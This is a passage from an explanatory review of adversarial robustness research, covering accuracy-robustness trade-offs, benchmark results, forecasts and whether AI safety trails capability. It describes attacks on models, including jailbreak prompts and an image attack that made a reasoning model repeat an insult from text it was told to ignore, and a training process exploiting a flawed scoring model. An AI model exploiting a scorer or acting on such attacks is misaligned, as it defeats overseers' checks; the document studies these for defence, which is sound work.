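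Suppose we add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). This halves the error in the first weight but makes the second weight, which was right, wrong. If the variance of the second input coordinate in the test data is more than three times that of the first, the model's average error increases. The added example is correct, but there are too few other examples to determine how the model should fit it.

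Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, and Raghunathan and colleagues argue that it can lower clean accuracy in the same way. Their remedy is robust self-training, the method Carmon and colleagues used, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and a robust model trains on them. They proved that, for linear models without label noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never increases the clean error and makes the robust error equal to the clean error. On CIFAR-10, they trained with 500,000 unlabelled photographs and tested robustness with a twenty-step PGD attack.

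| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, with unlabelled photographs | Robust, with unlabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding the photographs raised the clean and robust accuracy of both defended models. It also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, to 96.4%, so that is the fair baseline for comparison. Against that baseline, the clean accuracy lost by using TRADES fell from 11.2 points to 6.7, and the loss with Mądry and colleagues' method fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, a reduction of about 40% in each case.

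It is less clear whether enough data would remove the rest. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were scarce, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap. An analysis by Min and colleagues may reconcile these results. They found that with small perturbations the gap first grows and then disappears as data increase, while perturbations large enough to change the true label leave a permanent gap.

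Researchers in 2026 mostly looked for the cause in training methods and network design. Wang, Ye and colleagues varied the strength of the training attack on images so close to a decision boundary that a change of less than 0.8/255 could fool the network. This changed clean accuracy but had almost no effect on robust accuracy, so attacking those images at full strength lowers clean accuracy with little gain in robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes part of the weakness to the network's last layer. Replacing that layer with one that measures distances to class averages made an ordinary network less sensitive to small attacks, but also less able to tell similar classes apart.

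In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026), adding extra dimensions to the input raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.47% to 95.63%. It also made the loss rise steeply along the new dimensions, which attackers could easily exploit. This shows one way that raising clean accuracy can reduce robustness, but not that every gain in clean accuracy does so. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) also questions whether the trade-off is inherent, and cites Nakkiran's view that it arises when the available classifiers are too simple. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt this explanation for deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

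### The dimension of machine concepts

Salvatore and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the huge range of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class. They call this set of inputs the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To estimate how many directions it extends in, they measured the variances λ of sampled inputs along independent directions and calculated

$$\text{dimension} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

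This measure of dimension equals 3 if the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others. It is 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for an ordinary ImageNet network. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it was about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so an attacker should need only a small change to reach it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions. When d is small, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so this is about 509 when d is 20. When d approaches 3,072, the simulated distance falls to about 50.

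Among the 18 networks compared, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional manifolds that were also farther from random images, which fits this explanation. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, such as horses and deer, the sampled images began to look like the right animal.

The correlation does not show that lower dimension causes robustness, because none of these networks was trained to reduce dimension. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had dimensions between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, so substantial robustness is possible without a low dimension. The ellipsoid model also predicts little benefit from reducing the dimension below 250, where the squared distance is already about 470, or 92% of its value at a dimension of 20.

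The confidence threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Salvatore and colleagues counted only inputs that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence, but robust networks' confidence is typically only 60% to 70%, even on photographs they classify correctly. The threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks. Moreover, an attack needs only to make a wrong class the most likely one, which requires far less than 90% confidence.

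The number of input values may matter too. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that adversarial examples become easier to make as this number grows, but did not establish whether the cause is geometry or network design. Salvatore and colleagues' account gives more reason for hope, because better training can reduce the dimension of a network's concepts but not the number of pixels.

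### Which explanations fit the gains

A shortage of useful training data best explains the largest gains in robust accuracy. Adding photographs and adding synthetic images each raised robust accuracy by around nine points in networks of the same size, by reducing the gap between training and test performance that Schmidt and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had found. The success of synthetic images suggests a modified theory, in which the original dataset contained more usable information than networks could learn from it directly.

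A fixed trade-off fits the benchmark results less well. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% in Mądry and colleagues' model to 93.68% in the current record holder, while robust accuracy rose from 44.04% to 73.71%. If there is a limit on how high both can be at once, the early models were far from it. A limit may still exist close to 100% clean accuracy, where ordinary models could be using features that an attacker can easily reverse.

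A shortage of data is a weaker explanation for the gap that remains. With 20 million synthetic images, a WideResNet-28-10 showed almost no overfitting but still reached only 67.31% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula implies that unlimited data and network size would add only about ten points to the CIFAR-10 record unless the synthetic images also improved. None of the theories predicts how high robust accuracy can go on real photographs. Nor does any of them fully explain why the best networks still fail on about 1,600 attacked test images that an average person labels correctly.

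## Whether better ordinary models resist attack

General progress in AI has helped people build defences, mainly by giving them synthetic images and larger networks. But without adversarial training, more capable models do not become robust to strong white-box attacks. At the usual attack budgets, nearly all ordinary models keep less than a tenth of their accuracy. They have, however, become much better at recognising unusual photographs and at resisting attacks made for other networks.

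### Strong attacks on ordinary models

The ordinary networks on RobustBench, which have zero robust accuracy, are fairly old designs trained on a single dataset, so a larger model trained on more data might do better. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, used a PGD attack with a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255) to test networks that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet.

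| Network | Clean accuracy | After 10 attack steps | After 50 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same network, with Instagram pictures | 82.2% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| Twice as wide, with Instagram pictures | 84.2% | 40.7% | 0.3% |
| Six times as wide, with Instagram pictures | 85.4% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 65.3% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

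Under a ten-step attack, the extra pictures seemed to have made the networks fairly robust. Under a fifty-step attack, nearly all of that apparent robustness disappeared, while the adversarially trained network lost only eight points. The shorter attack had stopped before it found the adversarial examples. Orhan's perturbation budget is almost four times the usual one for ImageNet, so these scores are lower than a standard test might give, but the budget was the same for all five networks.

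Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in a much larger survey of 326 ImageNet models. Their main robustness score combines two simple attacks at 8/255, one with a single step and one with ten. They also ran AutoAttack. The table gives the average share of clean accuracy that each group of related models kept.

| Change to the model or its training | Under the simple attacks | Under AutoAttack |
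|---|---|---|
| Transformers: a larger training set (ImageNet-21k) | 21% to 17% | 9% to 5% |
| A first training stage without labels | 16% to 24% | 7% to 7% |
| A modern training recipe with 600 epochs | 12% to 47% | 3% to 5% |
| A vision-language model instead of a standard one | 18% to 10% | 9% to 1% |
| Adversarial training | 12% to 52% | 4% to 68% |

The AutoAttack budget was probably 4/255. Hesse and colleagues' score for an adversarially trained Swin-B implies a robust accuracy of about 57%, close to the 56.16% that RobustBench lists for that model at 4/255. A smaller budget would explain why adversarially trained models did better under AutoAttack than under the simple attacks. Ordinary models did worse despite the smaller budget, so the simple attacks must have missed many of their adversarial examples.

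The clearest case is the 600-epoch recipe, which looks almost as good as adversarial training under the simple attacks but keeps only 5% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves decision boundaries further from the images. If so, it does not move them far enough to matter at this budget. The recipe may also make gradients harder for PGD to follow.

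Vision-language models, such as CLIP, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. The 24 in this comparison average 74% clean accuracy and keep 1% of that under attack, so their average robust accuracy is below 1%.

Hesse and colleagues prefer the simple attacks for their overall ranking because ordinary models differ so little under AutoAttack. That is reasonable for a ranking that also covers qualities such as fairness and size, but it means a model can have a high robustness score in their main tables and almost no robust accuracy.

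### Small gains below the usual budget

Some evidence suggests that more accurate models are harder to attack. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures each. They looked for the smallest l2 change that would alter a network's answer, rather than setting a maximum size in advance. More accurate networks generally needed larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The most accurate network, at 89.57%, needed changes about as large as some adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Feng, Linsley and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a later version of the study, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*.

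However, the attack took only three steps per attempt. A short attack can miss adversarial examples that a longer one finds, as happened with Orhan's networks, so the true smallest changes may be well below the measured ones. Some of the correlation could arise because adversarial examples are harder to find in accurate networks.

Linsley and colleagues compared each attack with a map of the parts of the picture that people use to recognise the object, such as a monkey's face. The changes also matched these parts less well as networks became more accurate (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and match). A larger change is easier to notice, but people can still name the object if the change falls mostly on the background.

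A network can tolerate larger changes than an older one without having higher robust accuracy. Suppose the old network fails after changes of 0.2/255 and the new one after changes of 0.8/255. The new network tolerates changes four times as large, but both have zero robust accuracy at 4/255. A tester has to use much smaller budgets to see such differences.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel used AutoAttack to measure the robust accuracy of 144 ImageNet models. They compared the results with scores on 105 other benchmarks to see whether models that resemble human or animal vision are more robust. Some of these benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, and some compare its answers with people's. The "task performance" group measures accuracy on ordinary, damaged and unfamiliar pictures, so it is the closest to general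 ability. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each group's average score explains.

| Group of benchmarks | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Task performance | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the smallest budget, models with better task performance were somewhat more robust. At 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, none of the three relationships was statistically significant. The comparison is harder to interpret because the set includes some adversarially trained models, whose robustness does not come from general ability. Still, the weaker relationship at 1/255 is consistent with the idea that better ordinary models gain a small margin of robustness that a slightly stronger attacker can overcome.

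Some kinds of similarity to human vision predicted robustness better than the averages did. More robust models processed texture more like people do. Models that could still recognise objects after the objects' overall structure was removed tended to be less robust. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks with a front end modelled on the primate visual cortex, because these networks altered or hid the gradients that AutoAttack needs. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated the networks' robustness for the same reason.

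### Natural photographs and ready-made alterations

Ordinary models have improved far more on difficult unaltered pictures than on pictures altered to fool them. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs that an ordinary ImageNet classifier got wrong. In 2019, training Facebook's networks on Instagram pictures raised accuracy on this set from 10.2% to 61.0%, while clean accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 79.3% to 85.4%. The same networks scored almost zero after 50 steps of PGD.

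Later models do even better on unfamiliar pictures. Hesse and colleagues tested five sets of drawings, sketches, silhouettes and similar images. Standard models kept 56% of their clean accuracy on these sets and vision-language models kept all of it, partly because some sets use only 16 broad categories. The best vision-language model averaged 87%. But vision-language models kept only 1% of their accuracy under AutoAttack.

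More training data also helped against attacks made for a different network. Orhan altered pictures to fool a smaller ResNeXt, then tested the other networks on them. The network trained only on ImageNet lost 9.4 points of accuracy, and the largest Instagram-trained one lost 2.8. Newer models may therefore be harder to fool for an attacker who can't see them and has to rely on pictures that fooled another model.

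In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) estimated how such resistance grows with scale. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six kinds of change:

- random perturbations
- two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture
- pasted-in objects
- common corruptions such as blur
- artistic versions of the objects

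Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. With D as the number of training images, the fitted line is

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

Ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by about 3.2 percentage points. Going from ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures to 22 billion, a factor of about 17,000, lowers it only from about 36% to 23%. In a separate fit for model size, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the rate by 13.4 points. Models with more data also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59), so each estimate may include some of the other factor's effect.

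Data quality also seemed to matter. DINOv2-G, which was trained on a carefully selected collection of images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. The SigLIP models nearly matched it but were trained on about 155 times as many images.

These results do not show that scale improves robust accuracy. The attacks were black-box and did not limit the size of the changes to an image. They mostly applied a ready-made alteration to every model instead of searching for the change that would harm each one most, so the test is closer to an average over difficult conditions. It still reveals weaknesses in the models, because six people stayed above 93% accuracy on images with one of the geometric patterns while several models did much worse.

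### How closely safety scores follow capability

ImageNet-A and PGD both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but only one of them closely follows general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the difference as part of a wider study of AI safety benchmarks. Their title is a term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

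1. Give each model a capability score. For image models, this is clean accuracy on ImageNet. For language models, it is a weighted combination of 12 ordinary benchmarks, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71% for chat models).
2. Run the safety benchmark on the same models, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.
3. Rank the models on both scores and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

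If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models with no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For example, suppose four models rank in the same order on both scores, except that the last two swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.8, or 80%. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

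Accuracy on ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with clean accuracy, so models ranked almost exactly as they did on ImageNet itself. For accuracy under PGD at 8/255, the correlation was −41.8%. ImageNet-A is a fixed set of images that a better model can learn to recognise, whereas PGD generates a new attack for each model based on that model's weaknesses.

The two correlations come from different sets of models. Nearly all of the networks in the PGD test were adversarially trained, with budgets from almost nothing up to 8/255. Training with a larger budget generally lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, so a negative correlation is expected. It reflects this trade-off among defended models and does not show that better ordinary models become less robust. The AutoAttack results of Hesse and colleagues are better evidence about undefended models.

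Rank correlations also don't measure the size of a difference. Hesse and colleagues found that the more accurate of their 326 models tended to be more robust, even when they measured robustness with AutoAttack. Nearly all of the ordinary models could still have failed, since a model that keeps 5% of its accuracy ranks above one that keeps 1%.

Ren and colleagues found a similar split in language models. Scores on ANLI, a fixed set of questions that had fooled older models, correlated 81.5% with capability. Scores on three sets of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules, had correlations ranging from −28.4% to −42.8%. The 26 chat models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

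### More computation while answering

Some recent models can reason at length before they answer, which may also help them resist attacks. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that longer reasoning went with better resistance to many text attacks. McDonald and colleagues point out that the benefit was much smaller for images. Pictures altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot also fooled o1-v, an OpenAI reasoning model, 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

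McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only when a model's training has prepared it for something like the attacked data. A model told to ignore suspicious content must still be able to follow that instruction when the picture has been altered. In one experiment, they used pictures containing text that the model was supposed to ignore, and a white-box attack with a budget of 16/255 pushed the model to repeat an insult from that text. A higher attacker's loss means the model was less likely to produce the insult.

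| Model's adversarial training | Loss without a warning in the prompt | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Brief, image network only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Web-scale, then on instructions | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning greatly helped the most robust model but did not help the ordinary one. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but other experiments supported the same conclusion. With a smaller attack budget, which keeps the images closer to the less robust models' training data, those models also benefited from extra computation.

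McDonald and colleagues also gave the image network of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model brief adversarial training. Longer reasoning then made the model considerably more robust, whereas it had done little for the original version. In one example, the original model described a weevil's snout as absent and gave the wrong answer. The retrained model detected the snout and referred to it repeatedly in its reasoning. Longer reasoning can make better use of what the image network detects, but it can't easily correct the network's misreading of an object.

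Among ordinary multimodal models, too, the more accurate model isn't always more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, especially at larger attack budgets. Two models are too few to show a trend, and both are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The weights of most leading models are secret, so outsiders can't run white-box attacks on them and have to use black-box attacks or pictures that fooled another model.

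### Consistency on easy questions

The leading models of 2026 still occasionally get easy questions wrong when nobody is attacking them. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in sets of four closely related versions.

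The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. They could solve every family given several tries, so their failures were mostly due to unreliability rather than a lack of ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

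Part of such a drop follows from requiring several correct answers in a row. If p is the chance of a correct answer to prompt i on one try, then for n prompts and four independent tries at each,

$$\text{single-try accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{four-try consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^4$$

A model with a 97% chance of being right on every prompt gets all four tries right 89% of the time. A model that is always right on 94% of the prompts and right half the time on the rest also averages 97%, but it gets all four tries right 94% of the time. Consistency therefore depends on whether mistakes are spread across many prompts or concentrated in a few.

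Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This resembles the results for o1-v, although these pictures contained no attack.

The exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Each family began with a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which a failure would seem absurd. ImageNet-A began with a similar selection process, so later models may improve quickly on the exam without becoming robust to attack.

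This test is still much milder than a white-box attack. Every model gets the same four versions of a prompt, fixed in advance, and repeated tries only sample the model's normal variation. An attacker can tailor each change to the model and needs only one that works. The best models lost roughly 11 points when they had to be consistent on the exam, while most ordinary image classifiers lose more than 90% of their accuracy under AutoAttack. A model could pass every version of the coffee-mug question on every try and still miscount after a change to the photograph that no person would notice.

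## Forecasts and the case that safety fell behind capability

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A year later, robust accuracy was the only one of the four below its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. The results of later rounds of the forecasting contest fit that interpretation less well.

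### The 2021 contest

In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on the blog Bounded Regret, Steinhardt described six questions. Two were about geopolitics. The others asked for the best score by any system on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, on these tests:

- MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, with no answer choices
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level
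- Something Something v2, short video clips in which the model has to recognise an action
- robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The forecasting platform Hypermind ran the contest, which opened in August 2021 and closed at the end of September. Forecasters entered a probability distribution for each score. Hypermind paid them by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool and 60 to 70 participants, so the average payout was only about $20 per question per year.

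The next table gives the results for June 2022 from Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* (2022). The last column compares each outcome with the forecasters' 90% interval, the range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true score.

| Benchmark | Central forecast | Outcome | Difference in points | Position of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | above the interval |
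| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | above the interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | inside, towards the top |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | inside, towards the bottom |

If four outcomes were independent, two or more would fall outside well-calibrated forecasters' 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. The MATH result was especially far outside its interval. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered even a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

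Robust accuracy fell only slightly short of the forecast, but it had not improved at all since March 2021. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 66.56% that month, five months before the contest opened, and the forecasters had expected a gain of almost four points on that score.

Only robust accuracy fell short of its forecast, partly because of when the forecasts came due. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model released on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the MATH result would have fallen short too.

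### The later rounds

By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, compared with the 21% Hypermind forecasters had predicted in 2021, and the MMLU record was 86.4%. Steinhardt's 2023 review, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, covers only these two benchmarks. Robust accuracy had started to rise again by then. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% in February 2023, passing the level forecast for June 2022 about eight months late.

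*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024), an essay arguing that AI progress is fast, compares the 2021 forecasts for June 2024 with the best scores at that time.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2024 | Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32% | 87.9% | +56 |
| MMLU | 68% | 90.0% | +22 |
| Something Something v2 | 83% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 81% | 73.71% | −7.3 |

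MeanSparse's uncorrected 75.28% would still have left robust accuracy almost six points below its forecast. But this time video recognition, an ordinary capability test, missed its forecast too. Robust accuracy also improved more between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, gaining 7.1 points and reducing its error by about 21%, while video recognition gained 2.2 points and reduced its error by about 9%. The 2024 results therefore show a clearer divide between language models and vision models than between capability and safety.

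The 81% forecast has not come true. The highest later score under the full AutoAttack is Wu, Song and colleagues' 74.97%, and even the overstated claim for the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence was about 78%. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula, reaching 81% with the best current synthetic images would take more than 10²⁵ training FLOPs, at least 7,000 times as many as the record model used.

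### What one benchmark and one group of forecasters can show

Robust accuracy may have fallen short of its forecast because progress was slow or because the forecasters were too optimistic. The record rose by 7.3 points a year from 2018 to 2020. The forecasters expected a slower rise, to 81% in mid-2024, or more than four points a year from the 2021 record. The actual rise was about two points a year.

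Only one of the four benchmarks is a safety benchmark, so the 2022 pattern could easily be due to chance. If exactly one benchmark falls short and all four are equally likely to do so, there is a one in four chance that it is the safety benchmark. When two fall short, as in 2024, the chance that the safety benchmark is among them is one in two.

The forecasters may also have been part of the problem. Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2023. His own and those of Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did best, while Hypermind's did worst. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, thought a wider distribution might have put the MMLU outcome inside the 90% interval, but probably not the MATH outcome.

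Progress on MATH also surprised Samotsvety Forecasting, a separate group with a strong record. Steinhardt had paid the group about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score, and the June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt's reviews include no second group's forecast of robust accuracy.

Forecasters do not always underestimate capabilities, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey in which a later group of forecasters got most of the capability benchmarks for 2025 about right. Capability can therefore grow quickly without exceeding forecasts, so forecast errors are a poor way to compare the growth of capability and safety.

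### The argument in four steps

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes a related argument that does not depend on the forecasts. It concludes that worst-case robustness may keep lagging average-case capability, although many people in the field expected robustness to improve by itself as AI became more capable. It cites successful attacks on language models and on systems like AlphaZero, a program that plays board games at a superhuman level.

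Applied to the image benchmarks, the argument runs:

1. Robust accuracy measures a safety property.
2. Clean accuracy measures capability.
3. Robust accuracy has grown more slowly than clean accuracy, or at greater cost.
4. Safety therefore trails capability.

Steinhardt's version differs in its second step, which measures capability by performance in mathematics, general knowledge and video recognition instead of by clean accuracy on the same images.

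### Small pixel changes and real attackers

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that the standard test does not match what real attackers do, because an attacker seldom needs an altered picture to look identical to a particular original. Researchers often justify the test with the example of a self-driving car that misreads an altered stop sign, but an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over instead.

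The white-box test also gives the attacker powers that few real attackers have. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter usually can't see the model's weights or set the exact pixel values that reach it. But they can choose among thousands of pictures, crop or recolour them, and keep trying until one gets through. A model could do well on RobustBench and still let such pictures through.

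One reply is that a model which fails against small changes also fails against an attacker with the same knowledge and more freedom. If S is the set of small changes and T is a larger set that contains it, then

$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust accuracy against } T \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy against } S$$

The record of 73.71% is therefore also an upper limit on that model's accuracy against such an attacker. The reply supports claims about failures better than claims about progress, because a higher score against S does not necessarily mean a higher score against T, as the results on MultiRobustBench suggest.

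FAR.AI's reasoning is that vulnerabilities can also matter without a human attacker. Many proposals for making advanced AI safe train a main system with help from other models, such as one that scores its behaviour. Training changes the main system in whatever way raises the score. If the scoring model wrongly gives high marks to some bad behaviour, training may find that behaviour, much as PGD finds a harmful alteration. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that many such proposals will fail if the helper models are exploitable.

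On this view, CIFAR-10 tests whether anyone can make a network withstand a search for its mistakes, and the 8/255 budget is only a convenient way to set up the search. The analogy to a scoring model used in training is loose, because developers can limit how strongly training optimizes against that model and can retrain it when they find errors. Robust accuracy is better evidence of how hard such a network is to build than of how safe any deployed system is.

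### Clean accuracy as a measure of capability

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stopped being a useful measure of capability around 2020, because the record was already nearly 100%. AI became much more capable after that, so comparing robust accuracy with clean accuracy from 2020 onward makes robustness seem to have improved faster than capability.

Steinhardt's choice of MATH and MMLU avoids this problem but compares language models with image classifiers. The contest had capability questions about both language and vision, but its only safety question was about vision. By 2024, results on both vision benchmarks were below their forecasts, while results on both language benchmarks were far above them. A question about language models' robustness to attacks could have shown whether progress depended more on the type of model or on the type of property being measured.

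Later accounts of language models partly fill this gap. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, judges that adversarial robustness was "not improving much". *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness problems for language models are less clearly defined than the older image problems and harder to solve. If these accounts are right, capability has also outpaced robustness within language models. However, both are expert judgments that don't rest on a fixed test comparable to CIFAR-10.

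Another objection is that robust accuracy depends on capability. Better image generators and larger networks do improve it, but the tests of ordinary models showed that capability alone does not produce it, and Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* found that robust accuracy did not rise with clean accuracy.

### Growth, level and cost

The third step is weakest in its claim that robust accuracy has grown more slowly than clean accuracy. On ImageNet, robust accuracy has grown faster by every measure considered here, and on CIFAR-10, which grew faster before 2020 depends on the measure. The remaining gap between the two records does not support the claim, because a model's worst-case score can never exceed its average-case score. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* makes a similar point about the shortfall in the forecasts. Making a model better at everyday tasks does little to stop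 someone who deliberately searches for examples that break it, and people also have weaknesses, such as optical illusions.

By definition, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, but the definition doesn't set the size of the gap. A model that gave the right answer throughout the region around each picture would have equal clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, about 16 points of the record model's shortfall come from attacked pictures that an average person still labels correctly, so most of the shortfall is a real weakness. The definition also can't explain the missed forecasts, because the forecasters were predicting robust accuracy itself.

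The claim that robustness requires extra resources and trade-offs is stronger, since adversarial training takes several times as much compute as standard training and lowers clean accuracy. Testing also takes more compute and skilled work, because a robust accuracy score is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong.

Carlini gives an example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A paper at a leading computer-security conference described a defence that made the model more accurate when an attack followed the gradient in the direction that should increase the loss. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%, against a clean accuracy of 92%. Carlini was troubled that such a basic error could get through on image classifiers, the models whose robustness researchers know best how to test. Rando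 and colleagues likewise say that weak evaluations have often held back progress, even on "toy" problems such as small pixel changes.

### Money and demand

Capability research had far more money and commercial demand than safety research, so its faster progress may reflect greater investment rather than an easier problem. A reader commenting on *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* proposes judging the forecasts by improvement per dollar, because forecasters in 2021 probably expected less investment than followed.

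Other evidence supports part of this explanation. Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) attributes some of the misses on MATH and MMLU to underestimating how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. Forecasters also underestimated spending. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and generalist forecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. According to Planned Obsolescence in 2023, the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

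Bigger training runs directly raised the capability scores. Steinhardt attributes about 11 of the roughly 18 points gained on MATH between mid-2022 and mid-2023 to a larger base model, a better balance between its size and its data, and more training data. Most of the rest came from training the model on worked solutions that reached the right answer. OpenAI built the base model, GPT-4, for general use, so work on MATH benefited from an investment that someone else had already made.

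A defender of the argument can accept all of this, because safety still trails capability even if the reason is that people spent less on it. The funding explanation does, however, undermine the further claim that robustness is harder to achieve, and it implies that more money would narrow the gap.

More compute and data sharply raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet, but Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts much smaller gains on CIFAR-10. A lack of money could therefore plausibly explain the low ImageNet scores before 2024, but it is a poor explanation for the remaining CIFAR-10 gap.

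### The move to language models

Rando and colleagues describe research on attacks and defences shifting towards large language models. A leaderboard can stall because researchers leave, even if the problem has not become harder. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* suggests something similar happened in video recognition, where attention may have moved to language models in 2022.

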